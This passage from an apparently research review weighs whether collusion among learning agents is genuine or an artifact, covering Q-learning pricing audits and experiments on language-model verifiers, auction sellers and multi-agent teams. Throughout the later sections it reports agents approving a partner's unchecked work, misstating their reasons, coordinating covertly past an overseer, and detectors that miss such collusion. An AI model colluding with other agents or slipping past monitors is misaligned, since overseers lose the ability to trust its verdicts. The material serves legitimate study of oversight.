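
Prices usually returned even with random tables, so a return alone is poor evidence of a learned strategy. However, training made the return faster and more reliable.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call this test pivotal, but punishment can also produce a single attractor. Under the simple rule above, any two different prices lead to the competitive price and then back to 1.78. Calvano and colleagues had reported that 92% of their sessions returned to the long-run prices from every starting point, and took this as evidence that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation.

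They argued that the return wasn't mechanical because, after a small price cut, both sellers lowered their prices further before raising them again. They thought a stable system returning to rest would be unlikely to do this. But neighbouring entries in a table can contain unrelated prices, so prices can fall much lower before returning even without a punishment strategy.

### Pairing sellers with strangers

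Calvano and colleagues also re-matched sellers that had trained in different sessions. Their profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again as the sellers adapted. Because the sellers were still learning, the recovery doesn't show what they had learned in their original sessions. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn later repeated the test in a version with 20 prices and learning turned off, and average prices returned to the competitive level.

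Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran a *stranger test* on the same frozen tables they had audited. The idea comes from experimental economics, where researchers compare people who keep the same partner with people who meet new ones. A seller that has learned a general strategy should be able to use it with a stranger, whereas a high price that depends on a convention between two particular sellers should disappear. Over 2,000 random matches, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, equivalent to a drop in the average price from about 1.78 to about 1.53.

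The result rules out a collusive strategy that works with any similarly trained partner, but not punishment within a pair. Suppose two sellers from different pairs both use the simple rule above, but one learned 1.78 as its high price and the other 1.74. Their high prices never match, so they spend every other period at the competitive price, even though each has a genuine punishment rule. To check for this kind of mismatch, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers whose original pairs had settled on the same price. The index was still only 0.138, so the problem was how the sellers responded to other prices.

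The sellers also failed to adapt to a scripted opponent that did punish undercutting. It charged a high price until the seller undercut it, then charged the competitive price forever. Of the 2,048 sellers, 1,577 undercut it within four periods and never returned to cooperation. This is further evidence that the sellers hadn't learned a general strategy, though none had met such an opponent in training. Hand-written punishment rules fit in the same table and worked as intended, so the table's size wasn't the obstacle.

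### The most profitable deviation

Harrington's definition requires punishment to make deviation unprofitable, so the most important test is whether a seller could earn more by deviating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated the original calculation for a one-period undercut. The undercut was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs (92%). On average, the seller gained 0.035 immediately but lost 0.208 in later periods, after discounting.

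The *best-deviation test* lets the seller choose a whole plan instead of a single price cut. If the rival's table is frozen, the seller faces a decision problem with 225 states, so a computer can find the best plan exactly. That plan raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing the best response to their rival, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

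A single price cut can fail where a longer plan succeeds. Suppose the seller cuts its price to 1.62 and the rival responds by dropping to 1.54. If the seller then follows its own table, it matches the lower price and loses money overall. But if it stays at 1.62, the rival may reach a table entry that it hardly ever used in training, and the price in that entry might be 1.97. The seller then earns 0.42 in that period and 0.24 when the rival drops back to 1.54. If this repeats, the seller's average profit is about 0.33, slightly more than the 0.323 it earned by cooperating.

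This is the audit's strongest evidence against a full punishment scheme. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high prices last because the sellers never try profitable deviations. As random exploration fades, the sellers visit only a small group of price pairs, which leaves the rest of their tables poorly trained.

They predicted that more closely spaced prices would make this worse, since each seller would have more table entries to explore. The index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. But a table for 100 prices has a million entries, and training lasted only two million periods, so each entry received about two updates on average. The lower prices may therefore show only that these sellers had barely learned. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, where training continued until the sellers' choices stabilized, the profit gain with 100 prices was still 70%.

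### The conflict over best responses

The audit's 17.5% gain seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues' own check. They reported that both sellers played a best response in about half the sessions, and that on average a seller gave up only 0.2% of its possible profit. They concluded that even a very clever opponent could do little to exploit the trained sellers.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier check covered only cases where the seller changed one price and then went back to its own table. The original paper is ambiguous on this. It refers to best responses, which would include longer plans, but it also describes solving a system of linear equations. That fits the narrower check better, because the equations for the best plan contain a maximum and so aren't linear.

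If the check was the narrower one, the figures can be compatible. Calvano and colleagues found an average loss of 1.8% across all 225 price pairs, including those the sellers didn't normally visit. A plan that gained 1.8% at every step would add up to

$$\frac{0.018}{1-0.95}=0.36$$

or 36% of long-run profit, so a total gain of 17.5% is plausible. But if the earlier check did cover whole plans, the two studies disagree about how exploitable these sellers are. The length of training may explain part of the difference. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until their behaviour was stable, as in the original experiment, the average gain fell to 10.4%. Running the exact calculation on Calvano and colleagues' original tables would settle the question.

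The audit's claims are narrower than its title may suggest. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute the original equilibrium statistics. They accept that retaliation can deter a simple one-period price cut, but call the deterrence incomplete because it fails against better plans. Their results cover only tabular Q-learning in one simulated market, so they don't show whether sellers that use neural networks learn real punishment strategies.

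### The case for genuine collusion

The best evidence for punishment is that the sellers' memory and patience affect prices. In their 2023 note, Calvano and colleagues compared two ways of exploring in a market where the cost was 1 and the monopoly price was 2. In one, the sellers chose prices at random less and less often. In the other, every estimate started too high, so a seller tried each price until the estimate for that price fell.

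Sellers with no memory can't punish a rival for cutting its price. Those that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Those with inflated estimates ended at much higher prices, which Calvano and colleagues call *spurious* collusion. The result was similar when sellers had memory but gave almost no weight to future profit. Those with inflated estimates still charged high prices, while those that explored at random did so only if they were patient enough. The most patient of these earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit.

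We would expect this pattern from punishment, because a loss next period deters a seller only if it gives weight to that period's profit. Poor exploration alone doesn't obviously explain the pattern. The audit used a single value of δ, so it didn't test this evidence.

However, the comparison is imperfect, partly because δ also affects how fast a Q-learning seller updates its estimates. In the 2020 experiment, the profit gain fell to 16% when δ was reduced to 0.35, but it rose slightly when δ fell further, which Calvano and colleagues attributed to the change in learning. A seller could also take into account the losses that follow the price cuts it has tried, yet miss a better plan it has never tried. Incomplete deterrence therefore seems to fit both sets of results best.

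Calvano and colleagues also responded to the finding that sellers punish price rises. They point out that some standard punishment strategies do the same, so this behavior doesn't make the collusion spurious. But they find it puzzling that sellers would learn to do this by trial and error.

### Does the mechanism matter?

Abada and colleagues, whom Bichler and colleagues quote, argue that the harm to buyers comes from high prices themselves, not from the strategy or learning algorithm behind them. A buyer who pays 1.78 instead of the competitive 1.47 pays about 21% more, whether the cause is collusion or failed learning.

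The mechanism matters more for choosing a remedy. In the audit, changing partners removed most of the price increase when the sellers' tables were kept frozen. But in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, re-matched sellers that kept learning raised their prices again, so a regulator couldn't rely on changing partners once. Douglas and colleagues note that forbidding programs to use competitors' prices may not prevent high prices either, because their bandit sellers reached high prices without seeing that information. Proving a violation may also be difficult, since US antitrust law often requires some evidence of intentional coordination.

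Language agents differ from these sellers in ways that make genuine collusion easier. A Q-learning seller acts only on estimates from its own trials, and in the main experiments it remembered only the last period's prices. Language agents can propose an agreement in words, as some of Cahyono's pairs did, and can remember a long history of dealings even when their weights are frozen. They can also reason about a punishment they have never received or a deviation they have never tried. This makes them less likely to miss a profitable deviation just because training never led them to it, but they may also recognize a threat without thousands of periods of training.

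## Which experiments separate artifacts from collusion in language-model oversight?

In the pricing audit, researchers could calculate a seller's most profitable deviation exactly because the seller's strategy fit in a small table. A language model's strategy is too large for that, but researchers can still change one condition at a time and see whether the models behave differently. So far they have mostly done this with agents in games and markets, and rarely with trained debaters or verifiers.

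### Removing the reward and replacing the partner

Cahyono's experiments with the peer-verification game come closest to testing oversight. He resumed each pair's saved history several times from its second episode of mutual acceptance, changing one thing each time, so he was always comparing versions of the same pair.

Stopping the rewards without telling the agents made little difference. With GPT-6-Luna, both agents accepted in 78% of the episodes after the stop, compared with 83% when the rewards continued. With the other two models, both agents accepted in every episode either way. Announcing the stop lowered GPT-6-Luna's rate further, to the 56% already mentioned. The announcement had a much larger effect in a pilot with five pairs answering database questions, where both agents accepted in 12 of 25 episodes after an unannounced stop and in only 1 of 25 after an announced one.

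To check whether agents merely repeat their recent verdicts, Cahyono cut some histories off before the first mutual acceptance, leaving mostly rejections. He then changed the rule to allow verdicts based on summaries, and 88 of the next 90 verdicts were acceptances. The agents can therefore abandon a habit of rejecting. This is weaker evidence about a habit of accepting, because the new rule gave them an explicit reason to change.

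To replace a partner, he wiped one agent's memory but kept its name. With the rewards stopped, the remaining agent still accepted without the log in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The newcomer never did. In another test, he told the remaining GPT-6-Luna agents that their partner was new and remembered nothing. They again accepted without the log 73% of the time, and none of their 146 written reasons mentioned the change. This is further evidence against a bargain.

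When the rewards continued, mutual acceptance formed again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs that paired an experienced GPT-6-Luna agent with a newcomer, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two newcomers. Acceptance returned sooner mainly because only one agent still had to learn it, rather than because the experienced agent drew the newcomer into an arrangement. The experienced agents accepted 75% of the time and the newcomers 40%, so if they had decided independently, both would have accepted in 30% of episodes, close to the actual 33%. However, Gemini newcomers accepted 49% of the time with an experienced partner and 22% with another newcomer, so the partner may have influenced them.

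The pairs that began with an explicit agreement are the best candidates for a bargain. Yet they kept accepting in every episode after an announced stop, when neither side had anything left to gain. They differed from other pairs in relying less on past messages. When Cahyono deleted these messages for Gemini pairs, mutual acceptance continued in 22 of 23 episodes for pairs with an explicit agreement but in only 11 of 50 for the rest. He suggests that agents restate an agreement elsewhere in their memory, for example in the reasons they give for later verdicts.

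### Talking about collusion and acting on it

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, studied whether two members of a team would favour each other at the team's expense. In one of their tasks, six agents acting for software engineers share out work tickets. A formula scores every possible combination of choices, rewarding completed and urgent work and penalizing duplicates and poor matches of skill. If F(x) is the team's score for a set of choices x, and x* is the best possible set, the team's *regret* is

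$$F(x^*)-F(x)$$

The researchers can calculate regret from the agents' choices alone. But regret also rises when agents are simply bad at the task, so they use a second measure, *coalition advantage*, to find out who bears the loss. Each agent's own regret is the extra reward it could have earned by changing its choice while everyone else kept theirs. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the pair minus the average regret of the two inside it. If each outsider could have earned 3 more points and each insider 1 more, the coalition advantage is 2.

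Coalition advantage can miss some harm because it holds everyone else's choices fixed. Suppose the pair claims the best tickets first and duplicate claims carry a heavy penalty. An outsider left with a poor ticket may have no better option, so its regret is zero. The team's regret would still measure any loss to the team as a whole.

Nakamura and colleagues score the agents' messages separately from their choices. A language model reads the messages and rates the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. Two agents may plan to reserve the best tickets for each other but then make ordinary choices, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Agents may also gain an advantage without sending a suspicious message. A combined score would hide both cases.

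The main experiment gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting any use for it, and compared each run with one that had only the public channel. Coalition advantage rose for 11 of 19 models. Nakamura and colleagues present this as collusion in actions, but if the channel had no effect, about half the models would still show a rise by chance, and there would be 11 or more about one time in three. In their own statistical test, they found no reliable change, with an average rise of 0.31 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19.

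The conversation score rose reliably, by 0.51 points on average, but part of the rise may be ordinary planning, because a second channel gives the pair more room to talk. On one of the rating scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. When three people rated 36 of the transcripts, the model's rankings agreed fairly well with theirs on the simplest scale (rank correlation 0.67) but less well on the other two (0.37 and 0.42).

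One model, GPT-4.1-mini, may have used the channel to collude. With 50 repetitions instead of ten, the channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18 (confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30). The researchers picked this model because its earlier result was large, which makes a false positive more likely, and they describe the finding as exploratory.

In a different experiment, two agents were told to maximize their joint reward, and a monitor posted any private deals on the public channel. Coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. Exposing private messages can therefore disrupt collusion that depends on them, at least when the colluders are following an instruction.

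### High prices in an auction

In a market, prices and profits should show whether agents act on what they say. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a metals market with five buyers and five sellers, all language models. Each lot of metal cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer, and the competitive price was $90. In each of 30 rounds, the sellers wrote private plans, which another model scored for signs of coordination.

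| Condition | Average trade price | 95% interval | Total profit | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers can message each other | $90.52 | 88.06–92.87 | $451 | 381–521 |
| No messages | $87.71 | 86.18–89.69 | $613 | 385–919 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | 85.15–87.30 | $365 | 258–481 |
| Messages and pressure from the boss | $96.26 | 95.84–96.60 | $378 | 200–593 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | 95.65–96.55 | $450 | 326–579 |

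Messaging raised the coordination scores and the sellers' asking prices. But the intervals with and without messaging overlap for both trade prices and profit, and average profit was lower when sellers could message each other. With only ten sessions in each condition, the experiment is much better evidence that the sellers tried to coordinate than that coordination raised their profits.

Pressure from the boss had by far the clearest effect on prices, but that effect doesn't require collusion. The boss told sellers that management was tracking the average price of their closed trades, and threatened to decommission any seller that didn't keep its margins healthy. A seller can protect that average by refusing every low-priced trade, whatever its rivals do. This strategy is a trivial optimum of the score, and it fits the combination of high prices and modest profit. Agrawal and colleagues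 also consider that urgency may make sellers reluctant to lower prices without collusion.

The overseer read the sellers' messages, and sellers knew that they could lose their licences for colluding. If the overseer detected strong collusion, it also limited all further messages to five characters. Prices fell to about the level they had without messages, so the limit may have caused most of the drop. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate by sending a single downward arrow, which could mean "lower your price". Testing the message limit and the licence threat separately would show how much each one affects prices.

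Cahyono's save-and-branch method did not give a usable test in this auction or in a pricing game with two firms. In the pricing game, fresh firms started above the monopoly price, so replacing a colluding firm could end the collusion by raising prices further. In the auction, sellers with wiped memories copied the price in the public trading record. An intervention can reveal collusion only if researchers know how the same models behave when they aren't colluding. The peer-verification game has such a baseline, because fresh agents reject.

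### Reading transcripts and activations

Researchers could try to detect collusion as it happens instead of changing the conditions. *Transcript monitors* check what the agents write. *Activation probes* are small classifiers that take the numbers inside a model as input while it writes. Researchers usually summarize a detector's quality with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of collusion scores higher than a randomly chosen honest case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

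In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026), probes trained on committee discussions transferred to a blackjack game where players used hidden signals to share information about the cards. The best method of combining the probes' scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four models. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples, caught only 11 of 20 colluding games. The probes transferred only partly to environments where collusion arose without instructions. In one of these, the coordination was explicit in the transcript in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

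A probe's near-perfect AUROC can be misleading if every colluder was instructed to collude and no honest agent was, because the probe may be detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (2026) tested this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained by the published method ranked colluders above refusers only 46% of the time, no better than guessing.

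Mohsin and Rahman then trained a probe with refusers among the honest examples, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But the refusers' prompts also contained a sentence saying they had declined. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction and the private messages from the model's input, the AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The drop somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the probe had never been trained on such inputs. A more direct sign of the problem is that the probe still flagged 59% of episodes in which instructed agents neither made a deal nor voted for the colluders' option.

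Another probe was trained on activations from agents that all received the same prompt and chose whether to collude. With the instruction removed, it still distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73, so the activations seem to carry some information about the decision itself.

The table gives the results for 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 episodes without it, all with Qwen3-14B. Each threshold allows false alarms in 1% of the episodes without collusion.

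| Detector, used before the vote | Attempts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained by the published method | 6% | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | 18% | 0.72 |
| Best language model reading the discussion | 25% | 0.67 |
| Probe trained on free choices | 45% | 0.91 |
| Probe trained with refusers | 86% | 0.99 |

Collusion is also harder to detect before the vote than after it. A rule that flags any vote for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detects nothing before it. For language models that read the transcript, the AUROC is 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the option in public before the vote, which limits what any reader of the public discussion can find.

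If collusion is rare, most alarms can be false even at the better error rates. Suppose one episode in 1,000 involves collusion, and a monitor catches 45% of cases with a 1% false-alarm rate. In 100,000 episodes, it would catch 45 of the 100 cases and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. With the 86% detector, the figure would be about 8%. Such alarms could help select cases for closer investigation, but an alarm alone would be weak evidence of collusion.

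Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, without any instruction. Probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995, although they may have detected some trace of the training other than the goal. No probe yet shows whether a verifier approves bad work because of what it expects its partner to do.

### What each explanation predicts

To find that out, an investigator has to intervene. The table gives the approval rate that each explanation predicts after each intervention, for a verifier that approves most of its partner's false claims. The scripted honest partner is a program that submits the old partner's claims but reviews the verifier's own work honestly, regardless of whether the verifier approves its claims. The last row is instead a calculation of whether the verifier could earn more by checking carefully.

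| Intervention | Trivial optimum | Failure to settle | Correlated error | Strategic collusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the weights | Stays high | Stops cycling, at whatever level it had reached | Stays high | Stays high, but may change as the models' memories grow |
| Retrain with new seeds and learning rates | High in most runs | Varies widely between runs | High for the same errors in every run | May be high in only some runs |
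| Swap in a stranger as partner | Stays high | Falls if the old partner had learned special tricks | Falls if the stranger makes different errors | Falls, unless the verifier expects the stranger to reciprocate |
| Hide the partner's identity | No change | No change | No change | Falls, unless the verifier recognizes the partner's style |
| Remove the incentive without retraining | No change | No change | No change | Falls, if the verifier notices and believes it |
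| Close the message channel | No change | No change | No change | Falls, if the arrangement needs messages |
| Substitute a scripted honest partner | No change | No change | No change | Falls once the verifier sees that its favours bring no return |
| Compute the best deviation | No gain | Usually a gain, but none at a bad equilibrium | A gain that needs knowledge the verifier lacks | A gain now, and larger losses once the partner retaliates |

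These predictions assume that the verifier learned its behaviour through training. If it learned from rewards recorded in its context, as the agents in the peer-verification game did, announcing that rewards have stopped can also change a trivial optimum, so removing the incentive is a poor test of strategy. A bargain would explain the fall from 12 episodes to 1 in Cahyono's database pilot, but so would each agent separately ceasing to pursue points.

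Blocking messages between agents can also remove evidence that the verifier needs. When Cahyono blocked all messages between GPT-6-Luna agents, those with a history of mutual acceptance accepted only 4 of 60 pieces of work. This removed both the summaries and any chance to make a deal, so the drop in acceptance is weak evidence of which one mattered. A better test would deliver the evidence through a fixed form with no room for other messages.

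Calculating the best deviation is the hardest part to carry over from pricing. Investigators can estimate it by training a new verifier against a frozen copy of the partner that keeps its memory and so can retaliate. Finding a policy that earns more reward would prove that the old one wasn't a best response, but a failed search might only mean that the new verifier needed more training.

Repeating the task in a form without ambiguous answers is also useful, because a flaw in the environment can look like a failure of the models. Pu and colleagues did this with their twin language.

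### An invented case

In an invented example, a verifier judges 200 false claims from each of three provers: the partner it trained with, a stranger that trained with a different verifier, and a copy of the partner from before joint training. It approves 90% of the partner's claims, 30% of the stranger's and 28% of the earlier copy's. With samples of this size, the difference between 30% and 28% could easily be chance, but the 60-point gap between the partner and the stranger couldn't.

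The verifier hasn't learned to approve everything, which rules out the simplest trivial optimum. But it may have learned to approve everything in the style of the prover it was trained with. If it was trained with only one prover and rewarded for agreement, this would earn as much reward as approving everything.

Blind spots that both models had before joint training should also lead the verifier to approve the untrained model's claims, so they probably account for no more than about 30 points of the 90. The two models could still have picked up new errors from the data they trained on together. Training also may not have settled, and the partner may have found tricks that this verifier hasn't yet learned to catch. Strategic collusion could also explain the result if the verifier recognizes its partner and expects something in return.

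The next test should separate the content of the claims from their source. A neutral model rewords the partner's false claims, and the verifier receives them under an unfamiliar name. If the verifier still approves about 90% of them, the content explains the approvals. The same claims then go to a copy of the verifier saved before joint training. If the copy also approves about 90%, the partner is exploiting weaknesses the verifier had before joint training; otherwise, the verifier has changed.

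If approval falls to about 30% after the rewording, the cause is the name or the original wording. The investigator can restore them one at a time to test each. If the wording matters, an unrelated verifier can help show whether the claims are persuasive in general or contain a signal that only the partner's verifier responds to.

If the name or a private signal is the cause, the verifier may have learned a habit of approving this partner, or it may expect favours in return. To separate these explanations, the investigator keeps the claims, the name and the wording fixed, and changes only what the partner can do in return. In half of the trials, the investigator tells the verifier that this partner will review its work next week, and in the other half that a program will. If approval is 90% in both halves, that favours the habit explanation. If it is 90% when the partner will review the work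 and 35% when the program will, most of the gap depends on an expectation about the partner. This would be strong evidence of strategic collusion, provided the verifier believed both messages and the reward for each verdict stayed the same.

### A convention without a plan

A stranger test alone couldn't settle the invented case, because two models can develop a private signal without predicting each other. Suppose training rewards both models whenever the verifier approves a claim, and the prover ends some of its false claims with the phrase "as required". Let x be the share of false claims with the phrase, minus one half. Let y be how much more often the verifier approves claims with the phrase than claims without it. If b is the average of those two approval rates, the verifier approves a share of false claims equal to

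$$b+xy$$

We hold b at 0.5 to keep the example simple. Training then pushes both models to increase xy, so each step adds hy to x and hx to y. If x and y both start at 0.01 by chance and h = 0.1, every step multiplies them by 1.1, and they reach 0.5 after about 41 steps. The prover now uses the phrase in every false claim, and the verifier approves 75% of those claims.

If x and y both start at −0.01, the same process makes the absence of the phrase the signal, and approval again reaches 75%. But if a prover that always uses the phrase is paired with a verifier that has learned to approve claims less often when they contain it, only 25% of the prover's false claims are approved. The behaviour therefore disappears when a model is paired with one it wasn't trained with, even though neither model reasoned about the other and each update depended only on what had been rewarded.

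The opposite result can also mislead, because a strategic verifier may treat every similar model as a possible partner and so approve a stranger's false claims from the start. Passing claims between strangers therefore measures how specific the behaviour is to one partner, not whether it depends on expectations.

### Why the evidence may still mislead

Agents can begin a behaviour as part of a bargain and continue it out of habit. Cahyono's pairs with explicit agreements kept accepting after the payoff had gone, which shows how this might happen. An agent that continues the behaviour with a new partner may be following a lesson stored in its memory or a disposition trained into its weights. Wiping the memory can distinguish these explanations, but it doesn't show how the behaviour began. To study that, an investigator would have to intervene before the behaviour forms.

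A model's stated reasons may not be the cause of its verdicts. One DeepSeek agent wrote, "Note the reward is no longer paid, but still follow protocol. Accept." Accepting broke the protocol, so someone who trusted the explanation would wrongly conclude that the agent was obeying the rule. An agent's failure to mention its partner is also weak evidence, so the unchanged acceptance rate matters more than the 146 reasons that never mentioned the replacement.

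Models may also recognize a test. A strategic verifier that rarely meets unfamiliar partners could treat one as a sign of an audit and check that partner's work carefully, which would produce the same 90% and 30% as in the invented case. Nakamura and colleagues used realistic, interactive tasks to make models less likely to recognize a test, but didn't measure whether they did. In the auctions with an overseer, one seller planned to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

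Probes can also weaken when agents know they are being monitored. Rose and colleagues describe later work by other researchers in which colluding agents learned of the monitoring. The probes still ranked them well, but a fixed threshold could catch far fewer. Investigators can make tests less conspicuous by swapping partners at random during ordinary work, so that a new partner isn't unusual. Swapping also makes favours harder to return, so it may change the behaviour they want to measure.

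### When training rewards modelling the partner

Artifacts and collusion are easiest to tell apart when training does not reward predicting a partner. In many oversight loops, though, a debater wins more often if it can predict its opponent's reply, and a prover gets more reward if it can predict what the verifier will miss. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the computation behind those predictions. If the model later uses the same ability to exchange favours with its partner, the training objective explains why it reasons about the partner, and that reasoning explains the approvals, so a full account needs both explanations.

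Training can account for another model's responses even if the trained model does not predict them. An unrolled GAN adjusts its generator according to how the discriminator is likely to respond, but the trained generator makes no such prediction when it produces an image. A verifier trained in a similar way could approve its partner's work as if to avoid retaliation, without predicting what the partner will do. It would probably keep approving after being told that the partner could no longer retaliate, whereas a verifier that does predict its partner's response should change its verdicts.

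How the behaviour arose therefore doesn't always show whether it is an artifact or collusion, but an investigator can still measure how much the current verdicts depend on the verifier's expectations. In the invented case, the verifier approves 90% of its partner's false claims and 30% of a stranger's. Suppose the rate for the partner falls to 50% when the verifier learns that a program will review its work. About 40 of the 60 points between partner and stranger then depend on what the verifier expects from the partner, and the other 20 or so have some other source. Reassigning reviewers at random might remove much of the 40-point part, while the rest would need retraining or a different verifier.
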